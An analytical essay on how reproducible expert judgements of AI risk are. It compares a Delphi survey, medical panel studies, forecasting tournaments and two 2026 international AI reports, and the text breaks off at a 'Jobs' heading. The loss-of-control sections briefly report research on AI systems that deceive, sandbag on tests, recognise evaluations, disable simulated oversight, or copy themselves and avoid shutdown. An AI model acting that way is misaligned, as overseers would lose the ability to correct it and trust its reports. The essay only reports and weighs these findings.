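The team first set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion. Six experts who tested the questionnaire while thinking aloud found this threshold too low. Cybercrime, for example, already costs more than $10 billion a year by some estimates, and a threshold already passed can't distinguish one risk from another. Research on global catastrophes also tends to use thresholds of $100 billion or more. The team therefore raised the threshold to $100 billion.

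The severe level still ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no level. One panellist asked where to put such losses. An expert who gives that outcome 30 points must round it up or down, which changes their mean severity by 0.3, six times the difference between first and fifth place. Saeri and colleagues decided against a sixth level because it would have made the survey more tiring without adding much precision. Fatigue is a reasonable concern when experts already have to rate up to 24 risks in two scenarios, as well as the vulnerability and responsibility of many groups. Extending the severe level to $100 billion would have closed the gap without adding a level, but it would also have made that level very broad.

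The scale also equates different kinds of harm inconsistently. At the bottom of both the substantial and severe levels, one death corresponds to a loss of about $1 million. At the bottom of the catastrophic level, 1 million deaths correspond to $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. The original dollar threshold would have made this $10,000. Raising the threshold made the scale more consistent, but economic risks can still reach the top level more easily than deadly ones. Saeri and colleagues make a similar point about political harm, suggesting that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the 1 million listed beside it.

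These mismatches matter more because MIT FutureTech told experts to use the highest severity level when a risk could cause several types of harm. A risk that is catastrophic for privacy and negligible in the other nine columns therefore counts as catastrophic. This rule means experts don't have to weigh deaths against privacy, but the column with the most lenient thresholds determines the score.

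The time period is also unclear. In published comments on three risks, one or more experts put the catastrophic level at $20 billion a year, presumably because that adds up to $100 billion over five years. On this reading, fraud that already costs more than $20 billion a year is certain to be catastrophic, but an expert who thinks of a single disaster would give the same fraud few points or none. If a fifth of the raters added up the losses and gave catastrophe 100 points, while the rest gave it none, the average would be 20%, about as high as for dangerous capabilities.

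Another panellist objected that the scale counts losses without subtracting benefits. If a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would reach $100 billion and qualify as catastrophic, even if society became richer overall. Someone else asked whether to measure harm in absolute terms or against a world without AI. Neither approach is obviously wrong, and the choice could lead to very different ratings of unemployment or biased medical software.

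### What the experts counted

Experts also have to decide which harms belong to which risk. The organisers' definition of "false information" covers only what AI systems produce or spread inadvertently. Yet some of the published expert comments on it discuss scams and government propaganda, which are deliberate and have their own categories. Saeri and colleagues chose these comments partly because they were representative, but do not report how many experts shared each view. If many experts were thinking of scams and propaganda, false information ranked fifth partly because of harms that the organisers meant to count elsewhere.

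Risks that cause harm through other risks are harder to rate. One expert attributed much of the harm from chatbots to competition between developers and counted it when rating competitive dynamics. Another gave lack of transparency a low rating because its consequences fell under other risks. Both approaches are reasonable, but if every expert used the first, the ratings for competitive dynamics, governance failure and lack of transparency would include the harms they make possible, and if every expert used the second, all three ratings would be lower. The ranking mixes the two approaches, and competitive dynamics is tied for first place.

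A risk can also rank low because the scale doesn't cover the harm it involves. One of the 24 risks is the mistreatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer, but all ten kinds of harm on the scale concern people, their property or their environment. Experts were told to use the human rights column and adjust it, which several found difficult. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main figures and warn against reading its low ratings as a sign that experts consider it unimportant.

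More detailed instructions could settle many of these questions. But they would also build more of the organisers' opinions into the result.

### The 10% line

The study's best-known result is that the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years under business as usual. Saeri and colleagues call 10% a descriptive reference level and warn that small changes to the scale's definitions could move individual risks across it. Among the top five, false information could most easily fall below 10%, since its interval runs from 8.9% to 18.1%. In the mitigation results, the five risks that remain above 10% are even closer to it, at 11% or 12%.

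With so few raters, a single expert can change the results. If one of the 34 people who rated environmental harm had given catastrophe all 100 points in the mitigation scenario, leaving that person out would lower the average from 12% to about 9%, and environmental harm would no longer be one of the five risks that stay above 10%.

Despite their warning, Saeri and colleagues write that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, repeats this, and MIT Sloan, the university's business school, describes the risks in a heading as "far above standard tolerability thresholds". The comparison is shaky because the guidelines behind it come from American agencies that manage dams, and engineers can check their estimates against records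 of dam failures. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the panel's figures summarise "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They also note that domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

The numbers do support the weaker claim that these experts, as a group, do not consider an AI catastrophe by 2030 a remote possibility, since the average stays above 5% for all 24 risks even with mitigations. The count of 18 is much less useful to a policymaker, because it would change if the organisers set the threshold at 12% or defined catastrophe a little differently. The team did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and adding up the 18 probabilities would not give it, because the same event could count under several risks.

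### The same question in other words

The Delphi study used one wording throughout, so it can't show directly how much a different wording would have changed the answers. Surveys that give different wordings to different people can measure this effect. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answers gave this a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when it would be possible to automate every occupation, and the combined answers gave that a 50% chance by 2116.

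These two dates should be close, since an occupation consists of tasks, but the wording moved the forecast by 69 years. The answer to the first question had moved by 13 years since the 2022 survey, a period in which ChatGPT appeared and AI advanced quickly. The forecasts are now well out of date, but a gap this large shows that even specialists do not simply report a settled opinion when asked for a number.

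The same survey varied its question about human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5% when the question covered any cause related to AI and 10% when it specified humans' inability to control advanced AI as the cause. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Specific details probably make a danger easier to imagine, and several of the 24 definitions in the Delphi study contain them. The definition of dangerous capabilities lists deception, weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that spread by themselves, while the one for governance failure refers to inadequate frameworks and oversight. If vivid details have the same effect there, part of the gap between 21.5% and about 14% comes from how the organisers described the two risks.

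## Whether a different panel would give the same answer

The organisers of a panel could easily have ended up with different panellists. The direct way to find out how much this matters is to recruit several panels separately, give them the same material and compare their answers. Medical researchers have run parallel panels like this since the 1990s.

### Parallel panels in medicine

The RAND Corporation and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed a panel method for judging whether doctors perform an operation too often or too rarely. Panellists read descriptions of many types of patient and rate how appropriate the operation is for each, from 1 to 9. According to *SEaRCH™ expert panel process*, a median rating of 1 to 3 means the operation is inappropriate, 4 to 6 uncertain, and 7 to 9 appropriate. An "appropriate" or "inappropriate" verdict doesn't stand if panellists disagree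 too much, for example if one chooses 1 and another 9.

Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, tested the method on coronary revascularization (restoring blood flow to the heart) and hysterectomy (removing the womb). Medical societies nominated experts, and the team randomly selected three panels of nine for each procedure, balanced by specialty.

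| Verdict | Agreement between panels | Three-way kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Heart operation inappropriate | 94% to 96% | 0.52 |
| Heart operation necessary | 92% to 93% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy inappropriate | 70% to 88% | 0.51 |

The kappas for "inappropriate" are almost equal, although the panels agreed much more often about the heart operation than about hysterectomy. Kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance, which is high when panels rarely use a verdict. If the panels for each operation used "inappropriate" about as often as each other, the figures imply that they gave that verdict to only about 5% of the heart scenarios but more than a third of the hysterectomy scenarios.

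Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's criteria to patients who had had the operations. The share of operations classed as inappropriate varied by 100%, so one panel's share was about twice another's. The share classed as necessary varied by only 20%. They conclude that the method can help to compare groups of patients but should not be used alone to decide an individual's care. Likewise, two panels on AI could rank the risks in the same order but disagree about which ones exceed a fixed threshold, such as a 10% chance of catastrophe.

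These panels met in person, but members of a Delphi panel never meet, so Washington and colleagues added a fourth panel that worked entirely by mail. Its kappas with the in-person panels were between 0.57 and 0.76, about as good as the agreement among the in-person panels. Nearly all the differences were between neighbouring verdicts. Only 3 of 636 hysterectomy cases, and no heart cases, were judged appropriate by one method and inappropriate by the other.

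*The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity* (Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues, 2012), a review of 37 studies of the method, reports kappas of 0.52 to 0.83 between panels and 0.64 to 0.81 when researchers repeated the ratings to test their stability over time. The two ranges cover different operations, so we can't subtract one from the other, but they overlap enough to suggest that some of the disagreement between panels comes from the inconsistency of individual experts. Shekelle also co-wrote this review. *Engaging Patients and Caregivers Managing Rare Diseases*, a plan for two later panels, is less favourable, calling the reproducibility of panel findings "rarely better than moderate".

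### Panels with different members

The panels in Shekelle's test had the same mix of specialties. *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* (1999) compares panels with different mixes. One panel had only ophthalmologists. The other two mixed several specialties, and one of these met while the other worked by mail. The ophthalmologists, whose specialty performs the operation, found overuse in 0.4% of 2,894 scenarios, while the mixed panels found it in 6.6% and 7.3%.

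The disagreement over scenarios hardly affected the verdicts on 1,020 real operations, at least for the two panels that met. The ophthalmologists and the mixed panel each rated 92% of the operations appropriate, probably because few real patients resembled the disputed scenarios. The mail panel rated 70% appropriate and 26% uncertain. Panels with different members can therefore disagree more or less about real cases than about hypothetical ones, depending on which cases come up.

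### Discussion can pull panels apart

In *Conducting Online Expert Panels* (2011), Khodyakov, Hempel and colleagues ran the medical test of agreement between panels that is most similar to an online Delphi study. They randomly divided 119 health professionals into four panels of 19 to 40 people and asked which of 11 features belong in the definition of "continuous quality improvement", a family of methods for improving health care. Panellists rated the features, saw their panel's results, discussed them anonymously online for a week and rated the features again. A feature counted as important if more than two thirds of the panel rated it above 3 out of 5.

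At the end, the four panels agreed on the status of only 5 of the 11 features, with a kappa of 0.36. Khodyakov and colleagues had decided in advance to accept any kappa above 0.2, a lenient standard.

The discussion made panellists agree more with the rest of their own panel in 36 of 43 comparisons. But the published results also show that all four panels agreed on seven features before the discussion and only five afterwards. People can therefore converge within a panel without converging on what another panel would say. The results are not strong evidence that discussion drives panels apart, because only two features account for the change, and all four panels would still have agreed on one of them if one more member of a ten-person panel had supported it. In the Delphi study of AI risks, the experts also read each other's reasons between rounds, so their final agreement partly reflects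 which reasons this group happened to write down.

Larger panels reduce the influence of individual members. In *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys*, Manyara, Purvis and colleagues (2024) repeatedly drew smaller panels at random from three health surveys with 175 to 553 participants. Panels of 20 reproduced the full survey's median for 68% of the questions on average. This rose to 81% with 60 members and 90% with about 200.

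These figures somewhat overstate how reproducible the answers are, because they compare a small panel with the full survey it came from. If two panels of 60 each match the full survey on 81% of questions, and their mismatches are independent, both match it on only about 66%. The smaller panels were also drawn from people who had already agreed to take part, so they can't show what would happen if the organisers recruited through other contacts.

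### Who agrees to rate AI risks

Nobody appears to have run parallel panels on AI risk. Saeri and colleagues ran only one, but their confidence intervals indicate how much a second might differ by chance alone. Their experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21.0% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, with an interval of 15.1% to 27.5%. A second panel of the same size would have its own sampling error, so its estimate could be about 9 percentage points higher or lower without any real disagreement between the panels.

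This calculation assumes that both panels come from the same pool of willing experts, which is doubtful. Four in five experts the team could track never completed the survey. The remaining 109 panel members came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who nominate themselves for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. They also note that 79% of their panel came from Europe or North America.

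To see how much this could matter, suppose that one in five invited experts responded and put the chance of some catastrophe at 20% on average, while the rest would have said 5%. The average for everyone invited would then be 8%, and the risk would fall below the 10% line. The experts who did not respond may have been no less worried and merely busy. The organisers could check by asking a random sample of them one or two questions.

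Self-selection also begins long before experts are invited onto a panel. People who think AI is dangerous have more reason to make a career of studying its dangers, much as doctors who believe in an operation have more reason to specialise in it. Inviting more specialists would not correct this, so organisers need to include people who did not choose to specialise in AI risk.

### Specialists and forecasters

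The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, brought specialists together with superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier competitions, mostly about political and economic events. The participants spent four months debating how likely various threats were to devastate humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and neither group changed the other's views much.

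Saeri and colleagues mention in a footnote that tournament estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. In the tournament's own report, the lower figure is the superforecasters' median and the higher one is the AI specialists'. Their estimates are far below those of the Delphi panel:

| Who answered | What counted as a catastrophe | Chance by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | About 800 million deaths | 0.01% |
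| AI specialists in the tournament | About 800 million deaths | 0.35% |
| Delphi panel, for each of its 18 highest risks | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 10% to 21.5% |

The superforecasters and the specialists answered the same question, so the 35-fold difference between their figures comes from who was asked. The Delphi figures are another 29 to 61 times higher than the specialists' figure. The Delphi panel and the specialists both had expertise in AI, so much of this second gap probably comes from differences in how catastrophe was defined.

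The difference in death thresholds alone could produce a gap of that size. Suppose the chance of a disaster falls with the square root of its death toll, so that a disaster 100 times as deadly is a tenth as likely. Lowering the threshold from 800 million deaths to 1 million would then make a catastrophe about 28 times as likely. The square-root rule is an assumption, and a steeper or flatter one would change the result a lot. The Delphi study also counted purely financial losses, and a loss of $100 billion is much easier to imagine than a million deaths.

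Saeri and colleagues also report means, which a few very high answers can pull far above the median, while the tournament figures are medians. The Delphi panel answered three years later, after rapid progress in AI, and divided 100 points among five levels instead of giving one small probability. The second gap includes the effects of all these differences, so we can't tell exactly how much of it the definition explains. In multiplicative terms, the difference between superforecasters and specialists accounts for about half of the total gap, and the rest comes from definitions, methods, dates and differences between the two groups of specialists.

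Saeri and colleagues write that their panel's judgements agree with estimates from forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. The tournament figures don't fit that description, but they also don't show that superforecasters would rate the Delphi study's risks 35 times lower than its panel did. People may differ most about the most extreme outcomes, and nobody has given superforecasters the Delphi questionnaire.

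Even very small probabilities can matter for priorities. A 0.35% chance of 800 million deaths amounts to 2.8 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance amounts to 80,000. A government could take the threat seriously on either figure but would probably spend very different amounts on it.

A policymaker also can't settle the matter by trusting whichever group has the better record. Superforecasters earned theirs on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and nobody has a record on human extinction. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, both groups badly underestimated progress on the tournament's shorter-term AI questions that have since resolved, and superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to the benchmark results that occurred. But someone can misjudge how fast AI improves and still be right that it won't kill hundreds of millions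 of people. Karger, one of the tournament's organisers, concedes in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the experts and the accurate forecasters "might both be wrong".

### An attempt to resolve the disagreement

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why the groups disagree about AI risk. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together under agreed rules to find what divides them. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the study, which had 22 participants. The "concerned" group were all AI specialists, and most of the "sceptical" group were superforecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues published the study in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

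The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. The participants discussed each other's reasons and then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would most change their views about 2100. One of the best cruxes was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

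Neither group moved substantially towards the other, and the participants did not expect the evidence available by 2030 to settle their disagreement. They expected that learning the answer to one of the best cruxes would close the gap of 20 percentage points by only about 1 point on average, though a surprising answer could still move people a lot.

The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that misunderstanding and lack of effort explain little of the gap. The groups made fairly similar forecasts for the next few years, but differed much more in their forecasts for later in the century and in how they reasoned about unprecedented events. The sceptics gave more weight to how rarely such disasters have happened, and expected society to change more slowly and respond to problems as they appeared.

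When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harm, the gap was much smaller, with medians of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The two groups may therefore disagree more about how soon AI will cause severe harm than about whether it ever will. However, both the period and the outcome changed, so we don't know which change narrowed the gap.

*Why They Disagree*, an independent analysis, places the disagreement in a similar area. It sorts what guests on a popular podcast said about AI risk into definitions, facts, causes and moral values, and traces their differences over existential risk mainly to beliefs about causes, such as whether designers can control the behaviour of a complex system. If this is right, a clearer questionnaire would not make the two sides agree.

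Other adversarial collaborations make this result less surprising. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars surveyed said someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could often run a study together and look at the results, whereas the participants in the AI project could only exchange arguments about events decades away.

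The institute chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap between 20% and 0.12% exaggerates how far two ordinary panels would differ. But it suggests that organisers can largely determine a panel's estimate of existential risk by choosing how many members come from each camp. If half the panel says 20% and the other half says 0.12%, the mean is about 10%, which matches neither camp's estimate.

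### Asking the same people again

A panel's answer can also change over time. The Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly surveyed AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public since 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, it asked how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 specialists and superforecasters who took part both times.

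The gap between the specialists' and superforecasters' averages fell by about half in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17. The specialists' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. On some questions about the pace of AI, the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the specialists. Their median forecast is that in 2028 AI will succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while the specialists' median is 2030. The groups may still disagree about catastrophe, since an invention can be as important as electricity without being catastrophic.

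Individual answers moved much more than the averages. Of the participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. If people had only been responding to the same encouraging news about AI capabilities, few would have lowered their forecasts that much. Some may have had good reasons, but many probably just answered the same question differently the second time.

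Smaller groups can move faster. The AI Futures Project, whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* describes how AI might come to outperform people at everything, revised its forecasts several times in 2026:

| Month | Revision |
|---|---|
| February | In 2025, measurable progress ran at about 65% of the pace in the scenario (a later estimate was 75%) |
| April | Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
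| August | Forecasts became slightly earlier |
| November | All the authors expected AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down |

The February figures come from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), and the April change comes from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also introduced new forecasting methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and felt somewhat more confident as a result. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced the November revision in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had given an even chance that AI would replace the best AI researchers before 2029. The group now gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will automate all white-collar work before 2028.

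The main reason was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their forecasting model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

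### Telling learning from instability

A policymaker should want a panel to change its answer when it has new evidence, but a panel that changes its answer without a good reason is unstable. A large revision by itself does not show which of these has happened.

A consistent forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance and sees a 4% chance of news that would raise this to 90%. Without the news, the figure should fall to about 48%, because 0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 48.3% = 50%. A sudden jump to 90% can therefore be reasonable, as long as the forecaster also expected a small fall to be much more likely. If a panel keeps raising its estimate by large amounts and never lowers it, it is probably learning, but too slowly.

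The AI Futures Project does fairly well on this test. Its evidence in February pointed to slower progress than its scenario, while its later revisions were toward faster progress. It also named the evidence behind the changes, so others can judge whether they were justified. But METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, which means much of the revision depends on one uncertain estimate. Several of the group's methods now point to 2027 or 2028, but they share evidence and assumptions about recent progress, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland and colleagues also accept that their earlier model was wrong but could not establish why, so the group's model may produce further surprises even if the group has learned from past ones.

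The larger panel may be raising its forecasts too slowly. In April and May 2026, the specialists' median forecast was that by the end of the year, the best AI would succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The specialists had expected the figure to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, but most of that rise happened within three weeks. This early result makes another upward revision likely, though it does not prove that the forecast was too low.

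Medical researchers can test for instability by asking panellists to rate the same patients again after a short interval, when the evidence has hardly changed. This is harder with AI because there is always news. Organisers could instead ask two separate panels to rate the same risks before and after the same news. If both panels' ratings shift in the same direction by a similar amount, panellists are probably responding to the evidence. If the ratings shift in different directions, panellists are probably responding to each other or answering inconsistently.

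Saeri and colleagues collected their ratings in late 2025. If a new panel answered their questionnaire today and gave higher ratings, we could not tell whether the difference came from the choice of experts or the passage of time. To separate the two, the organisers would have to invite some of the original panellists back and recruit a new panel at the same time. Comparing the returning panellists' old and new answers would show the effect of time, and comparing their new answers with the new panel's would show the effect of who was asked.

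## How the international AI reports are written and whether they agree

The people who write an assessment report choose the evidence, weigh it and word the conclusions, while members of an expert panel answer questions that someone else has written. Who writes a report could therefore matter even more than who sits on a panel. Two international groups published such reports on AI in 2026. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February, and the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) followed on 1 July. They answer several of the same questions, although they differ in scope and nobody planned them as a test of reproducibility.

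### Who writes and who decides

Governments asked for the International AI Safety Report at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The report lists 33 writers under him: two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A full draft then goes for comment to 24 senior advisers, to reviewers from industry and civil society, and to people nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, whose models the report assesses. The writers have full discretion over the content and adopt comments "where appropriate", and the Chair has ultimate responsibility.

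The 40 members of the United Nations panel write its report themselves. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years, and they elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting. They answer to the panel on content, and the panel as a whole makes the final decisions. The panel describes its report as a broad consensus and does not expect any member to endorse every point.

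Planning for the Safety Report began a year before publication, whereas the UN panel first met in March and published its report about three months later. The panel describes no outside review of its draft, but it plans to consult external experts for later reports. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the launch statement from the United Nations (2026). In the same statement, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy and coordinator of the panel's secretariat, calls the realities in the report "independently verified", but the report mentions no such verification.

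The short schedule may explain some slips. The United Nations panel writes in its summary that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but its chapter on the economy puts the figure at roughly 60%, starts from 1940 and covers only the United States. Bengio and colleagues describe their writing team as having over 30 members in one passage and over 100 in another, where they count the advisory panel. This inconsistency is more relevant here because readers who see the larger number may think that far more people drafted the text than did.

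### What the groups disclose about their methods

The table shows what each group states when it describes how it worked.

| | Bengio and colleagues | United Nations |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of authors | Not explained for the writers | Appointed for expertise, with a balance of gender and region |
| Search for evidence | Not described | Not described |
| Inclusion criteria | Not described | Not described |
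| Evidence cut-off date | Before December 2025 | Not stated, but sources run to 1 June 2026 |
| Outside reviewers | Organisations and many individuals named | None described |
| Disagreements among authors | Acknowledged but not itemised | Acknowledged but not itemised |

A second team could not repeat either report's method from these descriptions and could only answer the question using its own. If a relevant study is missing, readers also can't tell whether the authors rejected it or never saw it. Both reports have long reference lists, so outsiders can at least check the studies they cite.

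Unlike the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), neither group attaches a defined level of confidence to its verdicts on the questions compared below. Both use ordinary words such as "likely", "plausible" and "poorly understood", so two authors could agree on a word but have quite different probabilities in mind.

The groups also chose different scopes. In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues cover only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which were in the 2025 edition, partly to complement the UN panel's work and not because they judged these harms unimportant. The UN panel covers these broader harms, along with human rights and children's safety, but the General Assembly excluded military uses from its mandate. An official setting priorities from the Safety Report alone would not find environmental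 harm among the risks, although the 272 experts in the Delphi study gave it one of the highest chances of catastrophe.

The UN panel calls other expert assessments valuable but limited by their geographical mandate, their focus on particular sectors or a lack of continuity. The last two criticisms apply in part to the Safety Report, whose scope is narrow and changed between editions. The first applies less, since China, India, Kenya and Brazil all nominated advisers. The United States is not listed among the nominating countries, although many of the report's writers work there. The UN panel has two American members. In a foreword, Bengio calls the Safety Report the most rigorous assessment available. Neither group supports its view of the other's work or its own with a comparison.

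### Four verdicts side by side

| | Bengio and colleagues | United Nations |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons: verdict | AI can lower the expertise needed, but its effect on the overall risk is unclear | AI is lowering the expertise needed, but the extent of the risk is unclear |
| Stated confidence | "Substantial uncertainty" | "Poorly understood" |
| Main evidence | Trials with novices, tests of laboratory knowledge | An earlier update to the Safety Report |
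| Loss of control: verdict | Current systems can't cause it, but relevant abilities are improving | The risk grows as AI agents gain autonomy, and current oversight is inadequate |
| Stated confidence | Likelihood and timing "unusually ambiguous" | None stated |
| Main evidence | Laboratory tests of deception, test awareness and self-copying | Some of the same research |
| Jobs: verdict | No effect on overall employment so far, but signs of a decline for young workers in exposed jobs | Effects differ between countries because their institutions differ |
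| Stated confidence | Economists disagree about future effects | No "clear conclusion" possible yet |
| Main evidence | American and Danish employment data | American and Danish employment data |
| Pace of progress: verdict | Anything from a stall to a dramatic acceleration is plausible by 2030 | Progress has not slowed and may be accelerating |
| Stated confidence | "Substantial uncertainty" | "Potentially" accelerating |
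| Main evidence | Length of software tasks that AI can complete, expert scenarios | Length of software tasks that AI can complete, an index of about 40 tests |

The conclusions on biological weapons are almost identical. The others are compatible but could give an official rather different impressions, especially of how urgent it is to prevent a loss of control.

### Biological weapons and a later trial

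The near-identical conclusions on biological weapons provide almost no confirmation of each other. The United Nations panel writes that "studies show" the expertise needed is falling, but it cites no studies there. Elsewhere in the report, its only source on biological misuse is a 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also led. The panel cites no trials that it chose itself, which could have led it to a different conclusion.

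Bengio and colleagues describe mixed evidence on whether AI helps people acquire biological weapons. In a trial reported by Anthropic, AI systems without safeguards gave substantially more help than internet access alone with harmless tasks that stand in for acquiring such a weapon. Earlier trials had found little or no effect, but they were small, their participants may not have been representative and their models soon became outdated. In another study, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Some experts object that novices would still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures. Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI seems to give substantially more help than the internet alone, but that larger studies need to confirm this.

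*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, appeared in the same month as the Safety Report. In this randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory, help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. Bengio and colleagues could not have used the trial because it came out after the Safety Report's cut-off date. The UN panel had a later cut-off date and published more than four months after the trial, but it does not cite the trial either, because it took its evidence from an older synthesis.

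The trial would have weakened, but not refuted, the claim that AI gives substantially more help than the internet. If the novices were split evenly between two groups and about half of each group completed some task, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups would extend about 16 percentage points either way, so the trial could easily miss an improvement of 10 points. The results also concern laboratory bench work with models from mid-2025. An AI system could help someone plan and order materials without making them better at handling cells, and newer models may help more with both.

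The Safety Report's overall verdict would probably have stayed the same, since "substantial uncertainty" is compatible with a positive trial, a negative one or both. This makes a cautious verdict easy to reproduce. Two teams can agree that the size of a risk is unclear even if one privately considers it large and the other small.

### Loss of control

The reports differ most clearly on current AI systems. Bengio and colleagues conclude that these systems lack the abilities needed to escape human control. They note that agents fail at long tasks, can't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, and would have to combine several skills over a long period to escape. The United Nations panel makes no such judgement. It emphasises that existing oversight can't adequately manage the growing risk and that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions.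 These positions can both be true, but an official who reads the Safety Report may conclude that there is still time to prepare, while one who reads the UN report may conclude that safeguards are already overdue.

The reference lists are detailed enough to estimate how much evidence the two groups share. Bengio and colleagues cite 81 sources in their section on loss of control. The UN panel cites five in its main statements about deception, test awareness and keeping control of AI. At least three of these five are also among the 81:

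- Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *AI deception*, survey examples of AI systems that mislead people.
- Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*, study whether models recognise tests.
- Van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *AI Sandbagging*, study models that deliberately do badly on tests.

The two lists share 3 of their 83 distinct sources, so the corrected covered area is about 4%. This low figure is misleading because one list is much longer than the other. At least four of the panel's five sources are the Safety Report itself or works it cites, so the panel had little separate evidence on these points. The exact share depends on which passages one counts, because the panel also cites other work on AI agents in general.

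The groups also use one of their shared sources differently. The UN panel cites the survey by Park and colleagues as evidence that models lie and cheat to avoid being shut down. Bengio and colleagues cite it for a much milder example, in which an AI player in a game explained its silence by falsely claiming to be on the phone with its girlfriend. For tests in which models disabled simulated oversight, they cite other work and add that the models had been told to achieve a goal "at all costs". The UN report does not mention that instruction, although it affects how worrying the behaviour is.

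Uuk and colleagues gave a third verdict on part of this question when they labelled situational awareness "weakly implausible". Bengio and colleagues, whose cut-off date was about three months later, write that leading models are starting to show instances of it reliably. Bengio and colleagues could use tests of newer models, which explains part of the difference. They also applied a lower standard, because a model can show instances of an ability without having it in general.

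Emphasis probably mattered as well. Uuk and colleagues gave their highest rating to the negative result by Phuong and colleagues. In their section on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues cite two papers led by Phuong. They use one to identify the abilities that would matter and the other as an example of the tests developers run, but they report no negative result from either. A narrative report can cite a study without giving its main finding any weight, and comparing reference lists would not reveal this.

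The writers' own research also influenced how the Safety Report treats the question. The report assesses each place where an AI system operates by how critical the place is, what the system can reach and what it has permission to do. These three factors come from *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, and Charlotte Stix is one of the report's writers. This is not improper, since organisers recruit writers for their knowledge of the subject, but another team might well have divided the problem differently.

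### Jobs

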